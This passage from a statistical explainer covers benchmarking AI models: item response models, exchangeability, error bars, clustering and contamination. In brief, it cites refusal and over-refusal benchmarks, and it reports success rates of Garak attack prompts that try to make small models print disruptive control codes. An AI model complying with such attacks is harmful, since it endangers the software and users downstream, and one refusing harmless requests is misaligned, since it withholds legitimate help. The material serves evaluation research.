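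The data did not support equal discriminations. The estimated values varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. On seven of them, the Rasch model still had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty with only about 170 AI models. The rejection looks convincing, but there are too few models to estimate each item's discrimination precisely.

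Rivera and colleagues dealt with this partly by pooling across items. They gave the discriminations a common prior, which treats the items as exchangeable in this respect. To test it, they split the models at random into two halves, chose the 25 most discriminating items in one half and estimated their discriminations again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination without the prior and 68% with the priors they used. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark, the figure rose from 38% to 76%. The items that had seemed most informative owed part of their high estimates to chance, as did the baseball players with the best early averages.

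Rivera and colleagues also gave the abilities a standard normal prior, so their analysis assumes that models are exchangeable as well. The analysis makes short tests possible. For several benchmarks, about ten items chosen one at a time to suit each model estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They checked these results on models held out at random, which makes those models exchangeable with the others, but a model released later might not be.

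Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to test whether one ability could account for performance on all eight benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance in the benchmark abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They use three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for the third is weaker. Some criteria favoured two factors, and the only conclusion they regard as robust is that there are at least two.

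Refusal strictness, or how readily a model refuses harmful requests, had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01). Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusals, correlated at 0.89, but each correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests. A plain average of the eight scores therefore cancels part of what it is supposed to measure. When Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, the correlation between the ranking from 25 random items and the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

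### What a single ability leaves out

Separate exchangeability never required a single ability. The endless digits of $R_i$ can encode any number of traits, so a model with several abilities has the same symmetry as one with a single ability. A *multidimensional* item response model gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(a_{j1}\theta_{i1}+\dots+a_{jK}\theta_{iK}+d_j).$$

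Suppose one model has ability 1 in algebra and −1 in law, and another has the reverse. Each item has average difficulty and tests only one subject. Each model then passes an item 73% of the time in its stronger subject and 27% of the time in its weaker one. With equal numbers of algebra and law items, an analysis that gives each model a single ability would rate the two models equal and predict a 50% pass rate on every item.

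Describing the results of even a single benchmark may require more than one ability per model. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted various item response models to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden results. A two-parameter model with one ability assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 63%. Adding a minimum pass rate for each item, as if models could sometimes pass by guessing, raised this to 72%. With separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in longer contexts and requests for copyrighted text, it was 77%.

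Much of the first model's poor performance was therefore unrelated to the number of abilities, but using separate abilities still gave better results than the best single-ability model. Dividing the items into seven subject areas instead of three types of request made almost no further difference. Rivera and colleagues fitted a single ability to 296 HarmBench items, so that ability may be a blend of several.

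Accounting for too few abilities can also make models look less exchangeable than they are. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found a few items on which the two groups differed even at the same overall refusal ability. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models on ability at the relevant type of request. The sample is small, so real differences between the developers' models remain possible.

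Xie and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of 56 MMLU subjects. Their method partially pools the subjects by pulling their abilities towards a general one, and it chooses the strength of the pull by how well it predicts held-out data. The pull makes sense for most subjects. For example, the ranking of models in clinical knowledge was practically the same as the general ranking. In college mathematics, however, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.44.

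When Xie and colleagues forced all the subjects to share one ability, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. These models had done especially well on items in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics, and many of those items no longer appeared to separate strong models from weak ones. The share of all items with an estimated discrimination of zero rose from 19.6% to 30.0%.

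On the items that had zero discrimination even with separate abilities, models averaged 17.1% correct, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse. Wrong answer keys or tempting wrong answers could explain this. Modeling extra abilities would not fix a wrong key, so an evaluator should read such items before deciding how to model them.

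## Does the theorem apply to a benchmark with a fixed number of items?

De Finetti's theorem and the Aldous-Hoover theorem both assume infinitely many items, but SWE-bench Verified has 500 and the MMLU test set has 14,042. For a finite set of results, exchangeability alone does not guarantee that a mixing distribution exists. De Finetti's formula is often still a good approximation, and some useful guarantees don't need it.

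### The two-ball urn

An urn contains two balls, marked 1 and 0, and someone draws both without replacement. The results are equally likely to be 1 then 0 or 0 then 1, so they are exchangeable. An automated grader that compares two answers and picks a winner produces the same pattern if it is equally likely to pick either.

No mixture of iid draws gives these probabilities. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) explain why in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, using an example they credit to Persi Diaconis. If a mixing distribution $\mu$ existed, the probability of drawing two 1s would be the average of $\theta^2$ over $\mu$. That probability is 0, so $\mu$ would have to put all its weight on $\theta=0$. The probability of drawing two 0s would be the average of $(1-\theta)^2$. That is also 0, so $\mu$ would have to put all its weight on $\theta=1$ as well.

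A finite exchangeable set is *extendible* if it could be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence. The two draws cannot be extended even to three. Among any three results that are each 0 or 1, at least two must match. In an exchangeable sequence every pair is equally likely to match, so the first two would sometimes match, but the two draws never do.

Correlation limits how far a set can extend. If $n$ exchangeable results each have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their sum has variance $nv[1+(n-1)\rho]$. A variance can't be negative, so

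$$\rho\ge-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Results from the two-ball urn have a correlation of −1, which limits the sequence to two results. In the earlier example of a model that solved exactly two of three items, the correlation is −0.5, which limits the sequence to three. Results that extend to 14,042 items can have a correlation no lower than −0.00007.

Extendibility depends on the evaluator's probabilities, not on whether anyone can write more items. Suppose a leaderboard reports that a model solved 250 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, but not which ones. For an evaluator who knows only this total, the results are exchangeable with a correlation of −1/499, which is too negative for them to stay exchangeable if a 501st item is added. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) makes the same point about an urn that someone empties. Before seeing the total, an evaluator with a flat prior on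 the success rate had probabilities that extend to infinitely many items. The same prior would give extendible probabilities for a quiz on the capitals of the 50 US states, although there is no 51st state to ask about.

### How large is the error?

Diaconis and Freedman measured how far a finite exchangeable set can be from a mixture of iid draws in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose $k$ results are extendible to $n$. As in the proof of de Finetti's theorem, they behave like $k$ draws without replacement from an urn of $n$ balls, and drawing with replacement would give the mixture. The two procedures can differ only if someone drawing with replacement picks the same ball twice, which has probability

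$$\beta(k,n)=1-\frac{n!}{n^k\,(n-k)!}\le\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

The mixture therefore gives every event a probability within $\beta(k,n)$ of the true one. Calculating $\beta(k,n)$ is the birthday problem, with balls in place of days of the year.

If each result has only $c$ possible values, a second limit, $ck/n$, also applies. For passes and failures, $c$ is 2, so this limit is $2k/n$, which is smaller than the first when $k$ is greater than 5. Diaconis and Freedman give the limits as $k(k-1)/n$ and $2ck/n$, twice as large, because they define distance as twice the largest difference in the probability of any event.

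For 10 random items from SWE-bench Verified, the limits are 0.09 and 0.04, so the mixture misstates the probability of any event defined by their passes and failures by at most 0.04. The actual error can be much smaller. If the evaluator knows that the model solved 250 of the 500 items, the probability that it solved four, five or six of the ten is 0.661. The mixture, which corresponds to drawing with replacement, gives 0.656, and no event has a larger error than this one.

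For such a half-and-half urn, the error grows roughly in proportion to the share of the urn drawn, as *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) notes. With 100 of the 500 items, the largest error is about 0.05. With all 500, the approximation fails, because the evaluator is certain that the total is 250, but drawing with replacement gives that total a probability of only 0.036.

Volfovsky and Airoldi (2014), in *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays*, extend the result to separately exchangeable tables. The limit on the error becomes the chance of repeating a row or a column when drawing both with replacement. Suppose the invented table of three variants and four items is part of an exchangeable table of 30 variants and 500 items. The chance of repeating a variant is 0.098 and the chance of repeating an item is 0.012, so the limit is 0.11. Most of the possible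 error comes from the small number of variants, so having more than 500 items would hardly reduce it.

### The fixed-benchmark score and the population score

A model's *fixed-benchmark score* is its average over the particular items in a benchmark. Its *population score* is its expected average over the wider range of items that the benchmark should represent. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes the same two quantities as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in fixed-benchmark score but not in population score.

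The fixed-benchmark score and the population score need different error bars. Suppose a model always solves 50 items of a 100-item benchmark and solves each of the other 50 in 20% of runs. Both scores are 60% if the items are typical of the population. With one run per item, the observed average has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points as an estimate of the fixed-benchmark score. As an estimate of the population score, its standard error is 4.9 points, because a different 100 items might have been easier or harder. Ten runs per item would reduce the first standard error to 0.9 points but the second only to 4.1.

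Many evaluators calculate the standard error as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives 4.9 points here. That is correct for the population score but too large for the fixed-benchmark score. NIST found the same overestimate in real results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

An evaluator can learn the fixed-benchmark score without de Finetti's theorem by running every item enough times. Estimating the population score requires an assumption about how the benchmark's items relate to other items, such as that they all belong to an infinite exchangeable sequence.

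### Sampling fluctuation and latent fluctuation

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences with Applications to AI*, use de Finetti's theorem to split the variation in a score into two parts. For the average $\bar X_n$ of $n$ passes and failures with latent success rate $\Theta$,

$$\bar X_n-E[\bar X_n]=(\bar X_n-\Theta)+(\Theta-E[\Theta]).$$

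The first part, the *sampling fluctuation*, has variance $E[\Theta(1-\Theta)]/n$ because the results are independent given $\Theta$, so it shrinks as the evaluator adds items. The second part, the *latent fluctuation*, has variance $\mathrm{Var}(\Theta)$ regardless of the number of items. For the weak-or-strong variant with 100 items, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.30.

The same split works for any statistic $f$ of the results, with $E[f\mid\Theta]$ in place of $\Theta$. Suppose that changing result $i$ can change $f$ by at most $c_i$, and that the latent fluctuation is *subgaussian* with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. Lin and colleagues prove that

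$$P(|f-E[f]|\ge t)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\left(\frac14\sum_i c_i^2+\sigma^2\right)}\right).$$

For an average of $n$ passes and failures, each $c_i$ is $1/n$, so the sampling term is $1/(4n)$. In one of their examples, the sampling and latent terms add up to the true limiting variance, so in general an evaluator can't leave out the latent term.

An evaluator who wants to know one variant's own $\Theta$ should leave out the latent part. The figure of 0.30 above describes uncertainty before the test, and a test on 100 items would remove nearly all of it. The latent part matters if the target is an average over many possible values of $\Theta$, such as success rates in different subjects.

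The latent part cancels when an evaluator compares a random subset of $n$ items with the full benchmark of $N$. Given $\Theta$, both averages have an expected value of $\Theta$, so their difference has an expected value of zero whatever $\Theta$ is. In $\bar X_n-\bar X_N$, each item in the subset has weight $1/n-1/N$ and every other item has weight $-1/N$. These weights add up to zero, and their squares add up to $(N-n)/(nN)$. Putting them into the inequality with $\sigma^2=0$ gives, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

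$$|\bar X_n-\bar X_N|\le\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{2nN}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

For $n=5{,}000$, $N=14{,}042$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the right side is 0.0154.

### Six models on MMLU

Lin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models, three from Google's Gemma family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on all 14,042 MMLU questions. Each prompt included five worked examples. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so there was no randomness from run to run. The models answered between 45.1% and 74.4% of the questions correctly.

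The researchers then worked out how far the score on a random subset would be from each model's full score. All figures after the first column are in percentage points.

| Random items | Guaranteed 95% half-width | Actual 95% error, mean of six models | Actual 95% error, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 | 5.85 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.14 | 2.86 | 2.99 |
| 5,000 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

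With 5,000 items, 35.6% of the benchmark, the evaluator can be 95% sure of being within 1.54 points of the full score. The guarantee is cautious, because it allows errors larger than the half-width 5% of the time, but they occurred in at most 0.70% of subsets for any model and subset size. A normal approximation for a model that solves half the items gives 1.11 points, the same as the worst actual error. An evaluator who relied on that approximation could get the same 1.54-point margin with about 3,100 items.

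Lin and colleagues point out that the method also works for the gap between two models on the same items. The difference on an item can be −1, 0 or 1, so its range is twice as large and the guarantee for 5,000 items becomes 3.1 points. This is very conservative for similar models. If two models disagree on 20% of the items, the normal approximation gives at most 1.0 point.

### Random selection is enough

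The guarantee for subsets doesn't require an infinite sequence. In 1974 the statistician Robert Serfling proved an inequality for random draws without replacement from any fixed list of numbers. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate and sharpen it. If $\mu$ is the average of a list of $N$ passes and failures, and $\bar X_n$ is the average of $n$ random draws from it, then

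$$P(\bar X_n-\mu\ge t)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/N}\right).$$

Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each direction gives $t=1.54$ points for 5,000 of the 14,042 questions, the same as the guarantee from de Finetti's theorem.

An older inequality from Wassily Hoeffding has no denominator in the exponent. It holds for draws with replacement, and Hoeffding showed that it also holds without replacement. That gives 1.92 points. Serfling's improvement comes from the fact that the draws use up the list. If the first $k-1$ draws exceed their expected total by $D$, the remaining items must average less than $\mu$, and the next draw has an expected value of

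$$\mu-\frac{D}{N-k+1}.$$

Later draws therefore tend to correct earlier errors, and the error reaches zero once the evaluator has drawn the whole list.

The only randomness in this argument is the evaluator's choice of items, so the 1.54-point guarantee holds even if the list contains near-duplicates, or a long run of easy questions followed by a long run of hard ones. An evaluator who instead took the first 5,000 questions would have to judge that the order of the list was uninformative, which would be a poor judgement if the file were sorted by subject.

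The assumption of an infinite sequence matters slightly more for weighted scores. If the first draw from the two-ball urn has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, the weighted sum is always 1 or −1, so its variance is 1. For two independent tosses of a fair coin, the variance would be 0.5. Standard inequalities for independent data can therefore fail for finite exchangeable data. *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables* (Barber, 2024) shows this with an equivalent example.

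Barber proves that Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fixed weights, measured around the average of the full list, if the variance term is larger by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_N$, where

$$\varepsilon_N=\frac{H_N-1}{N-H_N},\qquad H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N.$$

The increase is 100% for two items, 27% for ten, 4% for 100 and less than 0.1% for MMLU. The correction is unnecessary for scores in which no item has a negative weight. This inequality assumes only that the $N$ results are exchangeable, so an evaluator can use it for a contrast, such as the algebra score minus the law score, without imagining items beyond those $N$.

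A random subset is still no more representative of the wider population of questions than the benchmark it comes from. If MMLU's questions are easier than those in the population they should represent, a random 5,000 of them will be too.

### From 57 subjects to a wider range

MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a model's accuracy varies greatly between them. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in its worst subject and 95.3% in its best. Lin and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty in the average of the 57 subject scores, treating the 57 as a sample from a wider range of subjects.

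The model described earlier treats subjects as exchangeable within each of four fixed domains (STEM, humanities, social science and other). Here, it gives the subjects' latent success rates in each domain a Beta distribution. The interval half-widths combine the sampling variation of the questions with the variation in latent success rates across subjects.

The table compares these half-widths with the usual ones, which treat all 14,042 questions as independent. The last column is a further calculation, based on the spread between subjects that the researchers reported. All half-widths are in percentage points at the 95% level.

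| Model | Average of subject scores | Independent questions | Lin and colleagues | Like for like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 3.29 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 4.79 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 5.20 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 4.01 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 5.26 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 4.70 | 3.2 |

The published half-widths are four to seven times the usual ones, partly because they come from an exponential bound instead of a normal approximation. For the same variance, that bound is 1.39 times as wide as a normal interval. The published half-widths also use upper limits in place of the variances.

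The last column uses a normal approximation throughout. If the subjects are a sample from one population and their scores have standard deviation $s$, the half-width is $1.96\,s/\sqrt{57}$. For Gemma 2 9B, $s$ is 15.52 points, which gives 4.0. These intervals are three to five times as wide as the usual ones. They may be slightly too wide for the researchers' target, because $s$ includes differences between the four domains, which the researchers hold fixed. Most of the widening is therefore real, though the published comparison overstates it.

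More questions in the same subjects would hardly reduce the half-widths in the last column. Halving them would take about 228 subjects. If an evaluator cares only about the existing 57 subjects, the differences between them are not a source of error. With an equal number of new questions in each of those subjects, the half-width would be at most 0.83 points. MMLU's subjects differ in size, which would increase the half-width somewhat.

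The choice of target affects comparisons between models. Qwen3 8B scored 3.9 points more than Gemma 2 9B. Their intervals are far apart when the questions are treated as independent, but they overlap in the like-for-like column. We can't determine from the overlap which model would do better across other subjects. Both models took the same 57 subjects, so comparing them subject by subject would be more precise.

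To check their assumptions, Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions into two random halves. For each model and domain, they calculated the correlation across subjects between the two halves' accuracies and averaged it over 500 splits. The averages ranged from 0.66, for Qwen3 0.6B in STEM, to 0.95, for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities. Differences in accuracy between subjects are therefore mostly stable, which is strong evidence against treating all the questions as independent with a single success rate. Splitting a fixed set of questions also makes the two halves of each subject slightly negatively correlated, so the check tends to understate this stability.

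A second check was a map of which subjects tend to be easy or hard for the same models, after subtracting each model's average. It showed some grouping by domain, but the domains are coarse, with college biology and college mathematics both in STEM. The map is also very noisy because it covers only six models. Even if no two subjects were related, about 80 of the 1,596 subject pairs would probably have correlations above 0.81 or below −0.81.

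Lin and colleagues say that neither check proves infinite exchangeability. The split-half correlations also can't show that the subjects represent a wider range. If MMLU's creators had deliberately chosen some very easy subjects and some very hard ones, the two halves would correlate just as well, but the results would predict performance on a 58th subject poorly.

Their half-widths also omit the uncertainty in the fitted Beta distributions. A domain has about 14 subjects on average, so even with unlimited questions, the estimated variance between its subjects would have a standard error of roughly 40% of its value.

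## Are the items of a benchmark exchangeable?

MMLU's subject labels are informative, because a model's failure on one law question gives an evaluator more reason to expect it to fail another law question than a biology question. Other labels can be informative too, such as the passage a question is about, its difficulty rating, its publication date or whether it was in the model's training data. Grouping the items by such a label sometimes makes them exchangeable within each group.

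### Why correlated items add less and less

Suppose $n$ items each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Dividing the variance of their sum, which the previous section used to limit negative correlations, by $n^2$ gives the variance of their mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_n)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes and the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, which is above zero whenever the items are positively correlated. This limit is the variance of $\Theta$, which doesn't matter to an evaluator who wants to know the value of $\Theta$. But if all the items are about one passage, $\Theta$ is the model's success rate on that passage, and the evaluator usually wants its success rate across many passages.

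The table shows the effect for a model that answers half of all questions correctly. Questions on the same passage have a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, and questions on different passages are independent. The *effective number* is the number of independent questions that would give the same standard error. For $n$ questions in groups of $m$, it is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$.

| Passages | Questions on each | Total questions | Effective number | Standard error (points) |
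|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 22.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 86 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 278 | 3.0 |

With 20 passages, no number of questions would bring the standard error below 5.0 points.

Even very weak correlations between items matter in a large benchmark. An item response model treats ability as a shared cause that the evaluator wants to measure, so only the correlation that remains after accounting for ability makes the items less informative. If this correlation averages 0.001 and all items are equally informative, the first 1,000 items provide as much information as 500 independent ones, and the next 1,000 add the equivalent of only 167. No number of items can provide more information than 1,000 independent ones. Such a small correlation is also hard to measure in advance. With 200 pilot items and 100 models, the standard error of the estimated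 average would be about 0.0007.

The shared cause may lie outside the items, as when one automated grader scores them all. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that adding more items does not reduce. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a model's preference for certain answer positions also adds such an error if the correct answers tend to be in those positions.

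### Shared passages and templates

Grouping works well for questions that share a passage. Suppose an evaluator considers both the order of the questions within each passage and the order of the passages irrelevant. Each passage then has its own latent success rate, drawn from a common distribution, just as each penny from the broken souvenir machine had its own chance of landing heads.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed a standard error for such groups, which statisticians call clusters. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ is the average of all $n$ scores, then

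$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

The first term is the usual squared standard error. The second adds up the products of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same cluster, so it is positive when a model tends to get those questions right or wrong together. If the scores within each cluster always match, each cluster counts as one observation.

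Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The effective numbers follow from Miller's figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
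| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |

The inflation factor is 3.05 on DROP and 1.10 on RACE-H. DROP has more questions per passage, and they are more strongly correlated. If all clusters are the same size, the correlation is about 0.5 on DROP and 0.1 on RACE-H.

Miller's formula estimates the variation between clusters from the evaluation's own clusters, so it needs many of them. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with up to 100 questions and found that clustered intervals missed the true success rate too often. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave intervals with the right coverage at every size. It had an advantage because the same model had generated the data, but when the data came from other priors, Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the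 conventional ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested these methods on real answers. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of school maths problems from templates, and the small maths model's results on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Part of this difference arises because 100 templates use up much of the pool of 250, which makes the 2.7 figure unusually small.

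In the second design, the usual 95% interval contained the full-pool score in only 51% of draws. Resampling whole templates, an alternative to Miller's formula, raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, the method's intervals contained the target 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software repositories and never when they came from one, because a single repository provides no evidence about how repositories differ.

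Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data and multiplying the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For ten templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten. But this method also pools across systems, and the correlation within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most systems. The method also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where the intervals from ten templates contained the target only 76% of the time.

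Evaluators must group the items at the right level. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, so the templates are related too. The grouping has an extreme effect in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with 6,690 questions from 118 expert-written rules. The paper estimates an effective sample size of about 130. Error bars that treat the questions as independent would be six or seven times too narrow.

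### Groups without labels

Some benchmarks have no passage or template labels, even though many of their prompts are nearly identical. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the groups from the text in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. For each possible number of clusters, an algorithm groups the prompts whose embeddings are closest. They assume that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate, with a flat prior, and Bayes' theorem gives more weight to the numbers of clusters that best explain the results. The overall estimate is the average of the cluster rates, with each cluster weighted equally.

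Tests of the method used four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. Two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. In cross-validation, clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4–73% and improved the log predictive density by 20 to 450 units. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

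The grouping also affected which model looked safer. In one set, the attacks try to make a model print control codes that can disrupt other software. These attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia when every prompt had equal weight. The rates were 26% and 24% with clusters from embeddings, and 20% and 23% with clusters that people had labelled, so Mamba looked safer only with the labelled clusters.

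These changes come mostly from estimating a different average. Thirty rewordings of one attack now count as one attack, which makes sense if the evaluator wants an average over kinds of attack. The intervals still describe only the kinds in the test. Pythia's interval in this example, with both ends rounding to 24%, is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about new kinds of attack. Items with similar wording also don't always give similar results, since changing one number can make a maths problem much harder.

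### Subjects and difficulty levels

Grouping the items by subject can restore exchangeability within each subject. The right error bar then depends on whether the subjects are a sample from a wider range, as in the MMLU intervals, or a fixed list.

Qiu showed the difference on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. When each simulated test used all the problems from 12 of the combinations, the usual 95% interval contained the target only 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of combinations, the interval contained the target 99% of the time. An evaluator who cares about a fixed mix of subjects can therefore keep the mix constant and use the usual interval, which will be slightly too wide.

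Difficulty levels, unlike passages, have an order. Two level-3 problems may be exchangeable, but levels 1 and 5 can't reasonably be treated as interchangeable draws from a population of levels. Grouping problems by difficulty restores exchangeability within each level, but pooling across levels requires a further assumption, such as that the log-odds of a correct answer fall steadily from one level to the next.

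Difficulty can also explain part of the correlation between results on tasks from the same repository. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu measured a task's difficulty by how many other systems had solved it. Accounting for difficulty reduced the typical correlation within repositories to 0.012, about a third of its previous value. Adjusting 40-task scores for their mix of difficulties reduced their standard deviation to about 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks without the adjustment. The adjustment helps when scoring a new system only if roughly the same tasks are hard for it as for the other systems.

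### Publication dates

Later items may be harder or cover different topics, and they are less likely to be in a model's training data. For a single model, an evaluator can separate items published before its training cutoff from those published after. The items within each group may well be exchangeable. But training cutoffs differ between models, so no single grouping of the columns works for every row of the response table.

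Dates are also a poor way to measure the effect of exposure, because newer models are both more exposed and more capable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used dates to estimate the effect in 69 older models. Only a few old, weak models could not have seen GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Exposure seemed to raise the log-odds of success by 1.7 or lower them by 0.8, depending on how the researchers weighted the items.

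Some benchmarks regularly replace their items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* explains that this makes leaked items worthless, but developers can still use the published batches to learn what kind of items to expect. Old and new batches are exchangeable only if neither the writing process nor the developers' preparation has changed in a way that affects the results.

### Items that a model has already seen

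*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. It splits a benchmark into seen and unseen items, usually without the evaluator knowing which are which. If a share $c$ of the items is seen, the expected score is

$$p=c\,p_{\text{seen}}+(1-c)\,p_{\text{unseen}}.$$

Unless the two success rates are equal or all the items belong to one group, this average describes neither group.

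In *CoEval* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model on 200 public science questions, then tested it on those questions and on 100 fresh ones. It scored 100% on the seen questions and 74% on the fresh ones. Merging all 300 would give a score of 91%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 95%, which contains neither score. The merged score would also put this model ahead of GPT-4o mini, at 83%, although GPT-4o mini did better on the fresh questions (81%).

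Part of the 26-point gap existed before the fine-tuning, when the small model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. Subtracting this difference leaves about 16 points attributable to memorisation. Because there were only 100 fresh questions, that figure is uncertain by several points.

The results can still be exchangeable for an evaluator who doesn't know which items the model has seen. If each item had the same independent chance of leaking, the results would even be iid given $p$. De Finetti's theorem would still apply, but $p$ would be the success rate on a supply of items that includes leaked ones. The benchmark items, however, are not exchangeable with the new questions that the model will face in use. More items from the same source would make the estimate of $p$ more precise without bringing it closer to $p_{\text{unseen}}$.

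If evaluators could identify the items a model has seen, they could treat seen and unseen items separately, but identifying them is often impossible. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that exposure is often unknown for models with closed weights. Even for OLMo 2, whose training data is documented, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found no method that could reliably distinguish seen from unseen parts of a benchmark.

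Dropping the items a model has seen may still leave its score biased, even if the evaluator can identify them. Suppose a model would solve 80% of 50 easy items and 20% of 50 hard ones, for a clean score of 50%. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of the hard items, its score rises to 74%. Without those 30 items it would be 63%, because the remaining items are mostly easy. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias in simulations based on pairs of models, one of which had trained on known test items. Removing seen items corrected the bias if leaks were unrelated to difficulty. Otherwise, the evaluator also had to predict how the model would have done on the leaked items if it had not seen them.

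Comparing public and private items needs similar care. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, has 500 of each, and models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public items. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models averaged 3.8 points lower on the public items, presumably because those items were harder. On *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several cognitive skills, ability estimates from public and private items correlated at 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public items. If a benchmark's creators choose the public items at random, the two sets are exchangeable before release, so any gap at that point is due to chance.

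The effect of exposure also varies between models. Xiao and Cheng compared original questions with paraphrases. Training on the test set increased a model's advantage on the original wording by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Among 47 public models, mostly from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, the median effect was zero, and rankings from original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997. But a model that has memorised a paraphrase can escape this check. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that the advantage from seeing test items shrank as pretraining continued, but could grow again during later training, to as much as 4%. Exposure to an item may therefore matter for one checkpoint of a model and hardly at all for another.

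### Items that current models fail

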